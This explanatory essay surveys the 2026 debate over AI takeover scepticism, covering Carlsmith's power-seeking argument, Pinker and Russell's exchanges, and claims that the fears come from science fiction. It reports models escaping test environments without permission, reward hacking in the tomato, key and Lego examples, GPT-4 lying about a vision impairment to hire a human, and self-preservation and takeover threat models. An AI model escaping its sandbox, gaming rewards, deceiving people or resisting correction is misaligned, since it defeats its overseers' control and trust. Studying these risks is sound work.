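# Scepticism that AI will develop a will of its own, and the claim that fears of AI catastrophe come from science fiction

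## What the dispute is about

Scepticism about AI takeover is the view that artificial intelligence will not turn against the people who build it. In a takeover, AI systems would gain lasting power over humanity against its wishes, and in the worst scenarios humanity would die out. Some sceptics hold that a machine will never want anything for itself. Others trace the fear to novels and films, or expect people to get better at steering AI as the technology develops. Their opponents, including some researchers building the most advanced systems, think a machine could become dangerous without a will or feelings. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued about this for years before the public took up the debate in September 2026.

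### The quarrel of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years training language models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task.) Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that those at Anthropic carry on because they expect any competitor to behave worse. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

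Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon in a reply quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the match between what an AI system does or aims at and what its developers intend. His personal judgement was that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered the risk from present systems low.

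The public already had reasons to listen to Coxon, because OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of testing environments and entered real computer systems without permission. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Fortune noted that sceptics have long seen the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products look all-powerful. Coxon had denied that this was a marketing stunt.

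Sceptics replied over the following weeks. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) cited a Blue Rose Research poll in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The firm is close to the Democratic Party, and some people have criticised its question design. Franzen disagreed with the majority. He argued that any AI powerful enough to end the human race would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that if he was wrong, people could fight back with the help of other AIs on their side.

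Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first PhDs in artificial intelligence in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. In his interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he said the public had come to fear that AI systems would come alive, notice that people exploit them and wipe out humanity. He called this "complete and absolute nonsense".

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued that the AI industry has imposed the idea of extinction on the public, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that journalists let it do so because they assume that the makers of a technology know best. Ball acknowledged that senior figures also hold the view. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

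### Three claims that come apart

Kaplan, Ball and Franzen reach much the same verdict, but their reasons include at least three different claims. The first is that AI will have no will of its own, meaning goals that a system has and acts on although nobody gave them to it. The second is that the fear of catastrophe comes from science fiction. The third is that people will be able to steer whatever they build. Michael Hiltzik's *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) touches on the first two subjects in one sentence, which describes a scenario once familiar from the *Terminator* films and now fed by AI systems that seemed to have "developed minds of their own".

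Any one of the claims could be true and the other two false. Even if no machine ever acquires a goal that nobody gave it, people may still fail to steer one because they word its goal badly. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simple AI program for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head, and stopped watering. Its only goal was the one its designers had set, but they still did not get what they wanted. Someone who began to worry about AI because of such experiments did not get the worry from a film.

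Even if everyone who fears AI got that fear from films, this would settle little about whether AI is dangerous. Nor does having a will of its own rule out human control, since horses have wills of their own and people ride them. AI might develop goals that nobody chose, and engineers might have worked out the danger without reading any fiction, but people might still keep control.

The sceptics disagree with one another. Kaplan finds the idea of machines that come alive absurd. Franzen is calm mainly because he thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine would value humanity, and his argument does not require anyone to have taught it to. He is therefore relying on the machine to have something like a will, and on that will being kind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, as a tool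 that may transform society and that people can control. They object to treating it as something like a separate species.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Whether a machine could have goals depends partly on how engineers make it. A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, used to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, engineers run the model on an enormous amount of writing, such as books, websites and program code. After each prediction, a training program compares it with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the right word would have scored higher. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in a way that fits its beginning, including a recipe, a contract or a story about a murderous robot.

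Post-training shapes this predictor into an assistant with a certain character and rules. Engineers give the model sample conversations to imitate. People or other AI models grade its answers, and the training program strengthens whatever in the model produced the well-graded ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can grade the answers by checking whether the solution is right or the program runs. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly seek improvements through post-training.

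Across the two stages, engineers choose the texts, the examples and the grades, and the model's tendencies result from those choices. No programmer writes the finished model's aims into it line by line, so developers have to test it to learn how close they came to what they intended.

A chatbot returns text and stops. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps by acting. To make one, engineers put the same kind of model inside another program. That program executes the model's commands, such as running code or sending a message, then feeds the result back to the model as new text and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. Kaplan told Lehmann that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but can't bite, and that agents are different.

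### Intelligence, goals, will and consciousness

Much of the dispute depends on four words that people use almost interchangeably about each other, because the things these words refer to usually occur together in humans.

Intelligence is a cluster of abilities such as learning, planning and drawing conclusions. A phone app that translates a menu has a small degree of intelligence. It does in a second a task that a person needs years of study to learn, but it has no goals.

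A goal is an outcome that guides the choice of steps. A courier who takes another street when the road is closed has the goal of reaching the address on the parcel. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a slightly stricter test for counting a machine as a planner. It must make and carry out plans towards an objective on the basis of some model of the world. A thermostat fails this test, while AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, passes it, although its model of the world covers only the board. Language models are harder to classify. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a model a planner. It would count as one only if it selected its outputs because they served an objective, and Carlsmith adds that the outputs alone may not reveal whether it did.

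Will, in the sense at issue here, means pursuing a goal that nobody assigned, as a dog does when it drags its owner towards the butcher's shop. A courier heading to an address chosen by an employer doesn't show will in this sense. Thorstad describes a small-scale example in software. Researchers trained an AI program to open chests with keys, but it came to treat collecting keys as a goal in its own right, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such simple programs are a poor guide to large language models, which can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

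Consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of a toothache. A person can have a toothache while pursuing nothing, and Carlsmith's test for a planner does not require the machine to feel anything. Consciousness and planning are easily confused in conversation. Lehmann put to Kaplan the fear that AI will "rise up and become conscious and eliminate all of us", as if becoming conscious were a step towards eliminating us. Critics of that picture call it anthropomorphism, the attribution of human motives or feelings to something that may lack them. The criticism is fair when the picture is of resentful machines, but it is weaker against the best-known careful version of the takeover argument, which mentions neither resentment nor consciousness.

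### The argument that the sceptics oppose

Carlsmith wrote that version while he was at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He first distinguishes takeover from ordinary accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. An agent with a faulty objective and a good understanding of its situation might resist people's efforts to correct it, because power helps with almost any objective. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, Carlsmith compares AI development to building a second advanced species, a picture that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

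The argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The labels are Thorstad's. Carlsmith asks whether all this will happen by 2070.

1. Possibility: people will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, that plan, and that understand what power over people would gain them.
2. Incentives: there will be strong reasons to build such systems and put them to use.
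3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Power-seeking: some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that nobody intended, and will do enormous damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has lost its power for good.
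6. Catastrophe: that loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's premises do not include human extinction. Humanity could permanently lose its power and still survive, so his conclusion covers more than extinction, the event whose probability Hubinger estimated.

Sceptics who say AI will have no will of its own are denying that it will seek power, but their claim addresses only part of that premise. Carlsmith traces power-seeking to "problems with their objectives", and an objective can be faulty because it arose by accident in training or because developers worded it badly. A sceptic who rules out only accidental objectives still has to account for badly worded ones, as in the tomato program.

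Sceptics who say that people will be able to steer AI may be denying alignment difficulty, if they mean that developers will learn to build trustworthy systems, or disempowerment, if they mean that people would notice a dangerous system and stop it in time. Franzen's argument that friendly AIs would help humanity fight back is an example of the second. His other argument, that a very intelligent machine would value human existence, is against power-seeking, or at least its deadliest forms.

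The claim that the fear comes from science fiction does not contradict any of the six premises. Ball nearly concedes this when he writes that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the numbers or probabilities. If he is right about the industry, its statements are weaker evidence for the premises, but all six could still be true.

Philosophers have also objected to other parts of the argument. Thorstad lists some who doubt that the required systems will be feasible by 2070, and others who deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. He himself challenges instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as survival and resources. In his view, this thesis supports the premises about both alignment difficulty and power-seeking. The premise about incentives gets less attention. In 2021 Carlsmith thought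 it possible that planning systems would play no important part in the economy, since translation and many other tasks seemed to need no planning. The leading companies have since made agents central to their business.

### What the sceptics do worry about

Several sceptics of an AI takeover still worry about other harms from AI. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Nicholas Grossman (2026) says AI causes widespread and multiplying problems, and objects only to the idea of a "digital demon that kills us all". Franzen sees people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others as a much greater danger than AI itself, and he favours political agreements on AI security at home and abroad. Hiltzik also tells his readers to worry about the humans behind the machines. Kaplan's concerns include cybersecurity and product liability, meaning who pays when an AI product does harm.

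Similar worries appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. It finds that some risks of general-purpose AI have already led to documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report sorts the risks into malicious use, which includes cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control over AI; and effects on society as a whole.

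Misplaced trust is a less obvious problem. Citing the same review, heise online reports that models can do well in complex settings yet fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. A person who has just watched a model solve a hard problem will naturally trust it with an easy one, and the tone of the answer may not reveal the mistake. Such errors can harm a hospital or a bank even if the system has no goals.

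## The case that intelligence brings no desire for power

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will have no will of its own. He accepts that a machine could have goals. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) described thinking as a kind of computation and motivation as a kind of feedback and control, neither of which needs a soul. But he denies that intelligence brings a motive with it. He was still arguing this in November 2026, when Shermer (2026) interviewed him in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* on whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

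### Dominance as a product of evolution

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and holds that the goal has to come from somewhere else. The philosopher David Hume made the same distinction in the eighteenth century when he called reason the slave of the passions. In a 2022 essay, Pinker wrote that a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to throw the game. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the essay with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

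On this view, human goals come from natural selection, which is competitive. Ancestors who won mates and resources left more descendants, so human brains combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals. Pinker called it a mistake to confuse a circuit in one primate's brain with the nature of intelligence, in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. People who design a mind can leave that circuit out. He wrote that such a mind could just as easily think like a shmoo, one of the blobby creatures in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* that use considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

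In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used examples from other animals to question the link between intelligence and dominance. They suggested that people might not see such a link if humans had descended from orangutans or elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for access to mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males compete. LeCun and Zador concluded that the pursuit of dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, and added that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest.

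These comparisons are better evidence about dominance than about survival. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent but differ a good deal in how much they seek rank, which suggests that the desire for rank has a separate source. But female elephants still flee from danger and defend their calves, and a herd can flatten a farmer's crops without seeking dominance over the farmer. LeCun and Zador make a separate argument about survival. They wrote that AI systems never went through natural selection, so the systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

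Pinker discussed self-preservation in a 2020 podcast debate with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. He pointed out that a honeybee dies when it stings a person, because evolution shaped it to protect the colony, and that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet. The phone makes no plans, so it is a poor guide to systems that do. The bee is a better example, but it also fits the rival view that an agent will protect itself for as long as this serves its goal. LeCun and Russell had argued over that view online in 2019.

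Russell answered that no serious thinker on his side of the debate expects machines to have a will to dominance, and called the idea a straw man. That is a fair description of Russell's and Carlsmith's views, but others have argued from evolution in public. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the Davos conference in January 2026 that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, as four billion years of evolution had shown, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* quotes the speech. Pinker, LeCun and Zador reject Harari's step from evolved creatures to machines, with good reason.

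Their argument has less force against a scenario that Pinker (2026) attacked in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in November 2026. The scenario comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and several co-authors published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligence covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It does so because the remaining humans have become "too much of an impediment", not out of rivalry or pride.

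### Training and competition as selection

AI systems did not evolve, but engineers do select among them. Post-training favours behaviour that earns good grades, and companies then develop the models that customers pay for and drop the others. This selection can produce drives that nobody intended, as it did in the program that learned to hoard keys. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, discussed such "alien drives" in the Clearer Thinking episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The episode's notes contrast systems that people "grow" with those they "craft", and compare the goals of AI training with the drives that evolution gave humans.

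Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would subject AI systems to natural selection. He wrote that evolution can happen without genes, as long as there are variants, some way of passing on their traits, and differences in how well they spread, and that competing AI systems meet these conditions. Companies and armies under pressure from their rivals would hand more and more decisions to whichever systems got results. Hendrycks expected the successful traits to include some that people fear, such as deception and the pursuit of power.

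The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this process has more in common with domestication than with natural selection. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by favouring tame animals, and people who choose among AI systems can likewise favour obedience. Boudry and Friederich did agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could become a grave danger.

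Pinker had used similar reasoning in his debate with Russell. Engineers could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its battery ran down, he said, but "We wouldn't buy one." However, buyers can reject only the faults they notice, such as a phone's whining. An agent that finishes a job by getting round a security rule may look excellent to the customer, and it may outsell one that follows the rule.

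Russell gave an example that involves no AI, which he credited to the computer scientist Danny Hillis. It treats the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm for maximising quarterly profits. Russell said that people warned about the consequences a century ago, but the industry in effect outwitted everyone else, although the private wishes of the people who worked in it counted for little. The example suggests that a competitive system can do great harm even if no part of it has a will to dominate. But the industry's human owners wanted the profits, so the example is weaker evidence about machines whose owners would suffer along with everyone else.

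Pretraining complicates the evolutionary argument in another way. A language model did not evolve by competing for mates, as humans did, but it learned from human writing, which is full of ambition, jealousy and fear of death. A model can continue such texts without wanting anything itself, but it has still learned the patterns of the human motives that LeCun and Zador expected machines to lack.

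A narrower version of the evolutionary argument still holds. Intelligence alone does not produce a desire for power, and no AI has inherited one. Whether a particular system acquires something similar depends on what its makers and buyers reward, and they may not know exactly what they are rewarding.

### The machine that takes orders too literally

Pinker argues separately against stories in which a machine causes a disaster by obeying. In the most famous one, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, people tell a superintelligent system to make paperclips and it turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including human bodies. In other versions, a system that controls the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one that has to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker compares these stories to King Midas, who wished that everything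 he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

Pinker calls stories of AI catastrophe self-refuting because they need two assumptions that he thinks no sensible person would combine. The first is that designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. The second is that a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter would fail to see what its makers meant. He wrote in Popular Science that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends, and that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter into the air. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still dismissed most doom scenarios as preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser".

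The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A con artist understands the victim's wishes well. Many people know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraception, because knowing evolution's "goal" doesn't make it theirs. Pinker's evolutionary argument supports this reply. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, a machine smart enough to grasp its makers' intentions may still not want to carry them out. In the debate, Russell made the related complaint that Pinker was counting a machine as intelligent only if it behaved as people would like. That definition removes the problem without showing how to build such a machine.

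Pinker answered that engineers never build for a single goal. A car has to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. He agreed that a powerful optimiser with only one goal would be a menace, but thought that nobody would build anything so stupid. Russell considered the number of goals irrelevant, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures. He was concerned with whether people would rank those futures the same way.

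Russell thought that, under fairly general mathematical conditions, an optimiser will push whatever its designers forgot to an extreme. Suppose a system scores each possible future by adding up a thousand things that people value, each multiplied by a weight. Anything missing from the list has a weight of zero, so the system can raise its score by giving up any amount of it for the slightest improvement in something listed. Russell's example was the colour of the sky, which no list of human priorities mentions because nobody has ever had to decide about it. Many people would still be very upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes.

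A passage about cancer in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* has become a test case. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to find a cure as quickly as possible. Within hours the system has read the whole medical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given everyone several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

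Thorstad objects that this assumes an outdated way of giving a machine its goals. Rewards could go badly wrong if engineers had to write them as short formulas, but language models understand instructions and a good deal of morality. He tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm".

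The answer is good evidence that a language model can interpret an order according to ordinary human values, even when the order leaves them out. Pinker said this ability was part of intelligence, and it makes the most literal versions of the paperclip story much less likely. The answer is weaker evidence about motives. GPT-4o was describing what it would do in an imaginary situation, with no laboratory to use. A company had also trained it to give answers that people approve of, and a system that meant to deceive people could have given the same answer.

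Goals can also be badly specified in training. A model may understand its instructions perfectly but have been rewarded for something slightly different. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, engineers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick when it let go. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end and let it fall. That was another simple program with no grasp of language, but the fault lay in the reward, and engineers still use rewards to train systems that do understand language.

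Pinker and Russell disagreed less about the future than about how to prepare for it. Russell told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings and then either make the systems safe or restrict them. But he worried that nobody could prevent a failure if everyone considered it too silly to discuss.

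### Why only a fragile body could care about survival

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, has a different reason for thinking that present AI has no will to survive. He argues from the enactive approach, which explains the mind by starting from how living things keep themselves alive. Quanta Magazine describes his argument, based on an interview with him.

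The starting point is autopoiesis, or self-creation, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined. A cell is the simplest example. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce its parts. Some of these parts form a membrane, which separates the cell from its surroundings and keeps the ingredients together so that the reactions can continue. If the process stops for long enough, the cell falls apart.

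In 2005 Di Paolo pointed out a tension in this arrangement. A cell has to be open to take in the matter and energy it needs to produce itself, but closed to remain distinct from its surroundings. Because its needs and environment keep changing, it has to adjust what it lets in and out from moment to moment. On the enactive view, this is where value first appears. Sugar is good for the cell because it helps the cell continue, and poison is bad because it doesn't. The cell has something at stake because its existence is precarious, meaning nothing guarantees it will go on.

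A language model has nothing comparable at stake. Even a terrible answer leaves the numbers that make it up unchanged. For a model to be autonomous in Di Paolo's sense, its output would have to maintain the structure that produced it, so that the wrong words would damage the model. The same applies to AI agents, because their actions don't keep the underlying model in existence either.

Di Paolo thinks a machine with a real stake in its survival is conceivable. He imagines a robot that can keep its skills only by practising them. Practising makes it overheat, so it also has to watch its temperature and energy supply, and it needs its skills to do this. Such a robot could not be indifferent to anything it did. If someone asked it to take on a job, it might reply, "Do you really need me to do that?", and suggest tomorrow instead.

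This puts him at odds with Hinton, who told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Di Paolo thinks that a creature that cares about anything cares first about existing, and that its other concerns grow out of that. Survival would have to be the core goal, not something a machine works out while pursuing someone else's task.

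Di Paolo explains what it takes to care about survival, but Hinton is predicting behaviour, which may not require caring. A chess program protects its king because the rules end the game at checkmate, and it would be odd to say that the program cares about the king. An agent could likewise protect itself without caring whether it survives. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who shares Di Paolo's doubts about AI's desires, told the magazine that a system with access to a person's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only role-playing.

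Di Paolo's argument is stronger against the idea that a survival instinct will appear on its own as models grow. Adding more text or computing power does not give a model a precarious body. Someone would have to build such a body deliberately, and Di Paolo sees little reason for a customer to want it. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

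### Whether sceptics also imagine machines as people

In his 2015 essay, Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that many of them never consider that AI might "naturally develop along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. The remark was partly a joke, but taken seriously it repeats the pessimists' mistake, since a machine has no more reason to resemble women than men. Elephants and shmoos likewise show that a clever creature need not be a tyrant, but they don't show what a machine will be like.

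If goals are independent of intelligence, a machine's intelligence gives no more reason to expect docility than domination. Franzen's hope that a very intelligent AI would value humanity therefore fails, as does the fear that it would naturally hate humanity. Pinker's more careful statements avoid this mistake. He told Russell that an artefact has no reason to seek domination when its designers gave it some other goal. On this account, docility depends on how well the engineers do their work, the question Carlsmith raises under the heading of alignment difficulty.

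Expecting a machine to be sensible is a subtler kind of anthropomorphism. A person told to cure cancer quickly will fill in many unspoken limits without noticing, and it's easy to assume that anything clever would do the same. In 2018 that was a guess about machines that did not yet exist. Language models have made it more reasonable, because they learned from human writing and were then trained as helpful assistants. But their common sense comes from their training, so a system trained differently may lack it.

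### How Pinker's picture of AI has aged

Several of Pinker's 2018 claims about the state of AI are now wrong. He knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and considered the concept barely coherent. DeepMind and OpenAI were already trying to build such a system. He wrote that self-driving cars were not ready for city streets, where driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. He also called each AI system an "idiot savant", with little ability to handle problems it wasn't built for.

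That description no longer fits. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that the best models at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training for these skills. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders, such as its failure to reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

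Russell also underestimated the technology. He told Pinker in 2020 that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, seemed to lack what general intelligence requires, and predicted that the field would stall unless it returned to older ideas. Pinker said he fully agreed.

Pinker also wrote in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. That claim has needed qualifying since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models had broken out of their testing environments, although escaping a test is far less than taking over a lab. His rejection of "foom", an explosion of self-improvement that begins the instant someone switches a machine on, has held up better. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who observed that an AI with a design for a faster chip would still need somebody to build the factory. Progress in chips, clinical trials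 and particle accelerators still depends on physical work of this kind, but mathematics is less limited by it because a proof can be produced without building anything.

Pinker's 2018 claim that a truly intelligent computer would understand "Grab the waiter" in context looks better now than it did then. No computer could be trusted to do so at the time. Language models now do it routinely, although Pinker complained in 2022 that GPT-3 was not set up to deal with intentions at all.

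His mistakes about the pace of progress don't affect the distinction between being smart and wanting something, but they do weaken another part of his case. In 2015 he reassured readers that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", which would leave plenty of time to learn from each small step, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Faster progress leaves less time to find out what a new system has learned to pursue before people start to rely on it.

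## The case that the fear comes from science fiction

If intelligence brings no desire for power, something else must explain why so many people expect intelligent machines to seize it. Sceptics have offered four explanations. One is that people get the idea of a murderous machine from films. Another is that people are too quick to suspect a hidden enemy. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks technologists imagine AI as a ruthless company because they work for ruthless companies. Several critics of the industry say that AI companies profit from frightening stories about AI.

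### Films, instincts, corporations and publicity

In their Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador wrote that science fiction treats it almost as a natural law that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. Their examples were HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and turns on the crew to protect itself, and Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

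In Popular Science, Pinker compares fears of AI to older legends. He likens the rebellious robot to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish folklore. Once evil robots had begun to seem "too kitschy to take seriously", he writes, pessimists moved on to a machine that obeys too literally. He compares this machine to the genie in the story where the third wish has to undo the first two.

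Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, thinks the fear is older than any story. In *AI Apocalypse Redux*, Shermer (2026) imagines an early human ancestor who hears a rustle in the grass. She loses almost nothing if she runs and it was only the wind, but she dies if she ignores a predator. Natural selection therefore favoured ancestors who treated most rustles as predators. Shermer calls the resulting tendency to find patterns in meaningless noise "patternicity", and the tendency to see an intention behind the pattern "agenticity".

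Shermer's latest example is a run of breakdowns in November 2026. Microsoft, several large banks and the American air traffic system all had failures within days of each other, and people began to suspect a single culprit, such as terrorists, a hostile state or AI run amok. He says a software bug and a surge of traffic hit Microsoft, a different bug hit Chase Bank, and the air traffic network became overloaded while engineers upgraded its routers.

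That is a good example of people seeing an agent where there was none. But the rustle in the grass is also an argument for caution, because running away is sensible when a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator is fatal. Whether the same applies to AI depends on how much harm a false alarm would do, and halting a useful technology could do a lot. AI also differs in that companies deliberately build agents to pursue tasks, so people who worry about them are not imagining an agent, though they may be wrong about what it will do.

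Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that it is technology companies that really pursue a goal so single-mindedly. The strawberry picker grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every start-up would like to. It also lacks what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether an action is a good idea. Nearly every adult has this ability, but in his view the market discourages the people who run corporations from using it.

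Chiang thought that the technologists were probably sincere and had unconsciously made "a devil in their own image". If the fear were a ploy to distract people from what the companies were doing, he wrote, Mark Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. In a 2023 New Yorker passage, reproduced as idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), Chiang described the real doomsday scenario as corporations using AI to destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholders.

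Russell drew the opposite lesson from the oil industry, his example of a powerful system with the wrong goal. He and Chiang both consider corporations dangerous, but they disagree about whether software would behave like one. Melanie Mitchell, who admires Chiang's argument, told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not first try to accumulate all the world's resources. If Chiang is right about the companies, however, there is some reason for concern that they choose what their models are rewarded for.

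The fourth explanation spread quickly after Coxon's resignation. Ball accuses Silicon Valley of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it themselves. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls talk of apocalypse "the narrative of Big Tech". Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In *The AI Con*, she and Alex Hanna describe pessimists and enthusiasts as two sides of the same coin, because both believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful.

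In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, explains how the story of AI catastrophe could make money. He writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that investors paying such prices expect the most powerful technology in history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he adds. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). His article attacks the "extinction fantasy" and appears under a large picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*.

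Quanta Magazine reported a case that supports this explanation. Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, failed to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The model then hired a person through the website Taskrabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track of the job. OpenAI's published account left all this out. GPT-4 did make up the impairment, but the researchers came up with the plan to hire a human.

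### The claim as a debunking argument

All four explanations concern the causes of a belief. They count against the belief only as part of a debunking argument, which is an argument that the cause of a belief has no connection with its truth. The full argument might run as follows.

1. People who expect an AI takeover do so because of films, an over-alert instinct, the business culture around them or the industry's publicity.
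2. These causes would have produced the same belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. The people who hold the belief have no other good grounds for it.
4. Therefore they are not justified in holding it.

The conclusion is about the believers, not about whether AI is safe.

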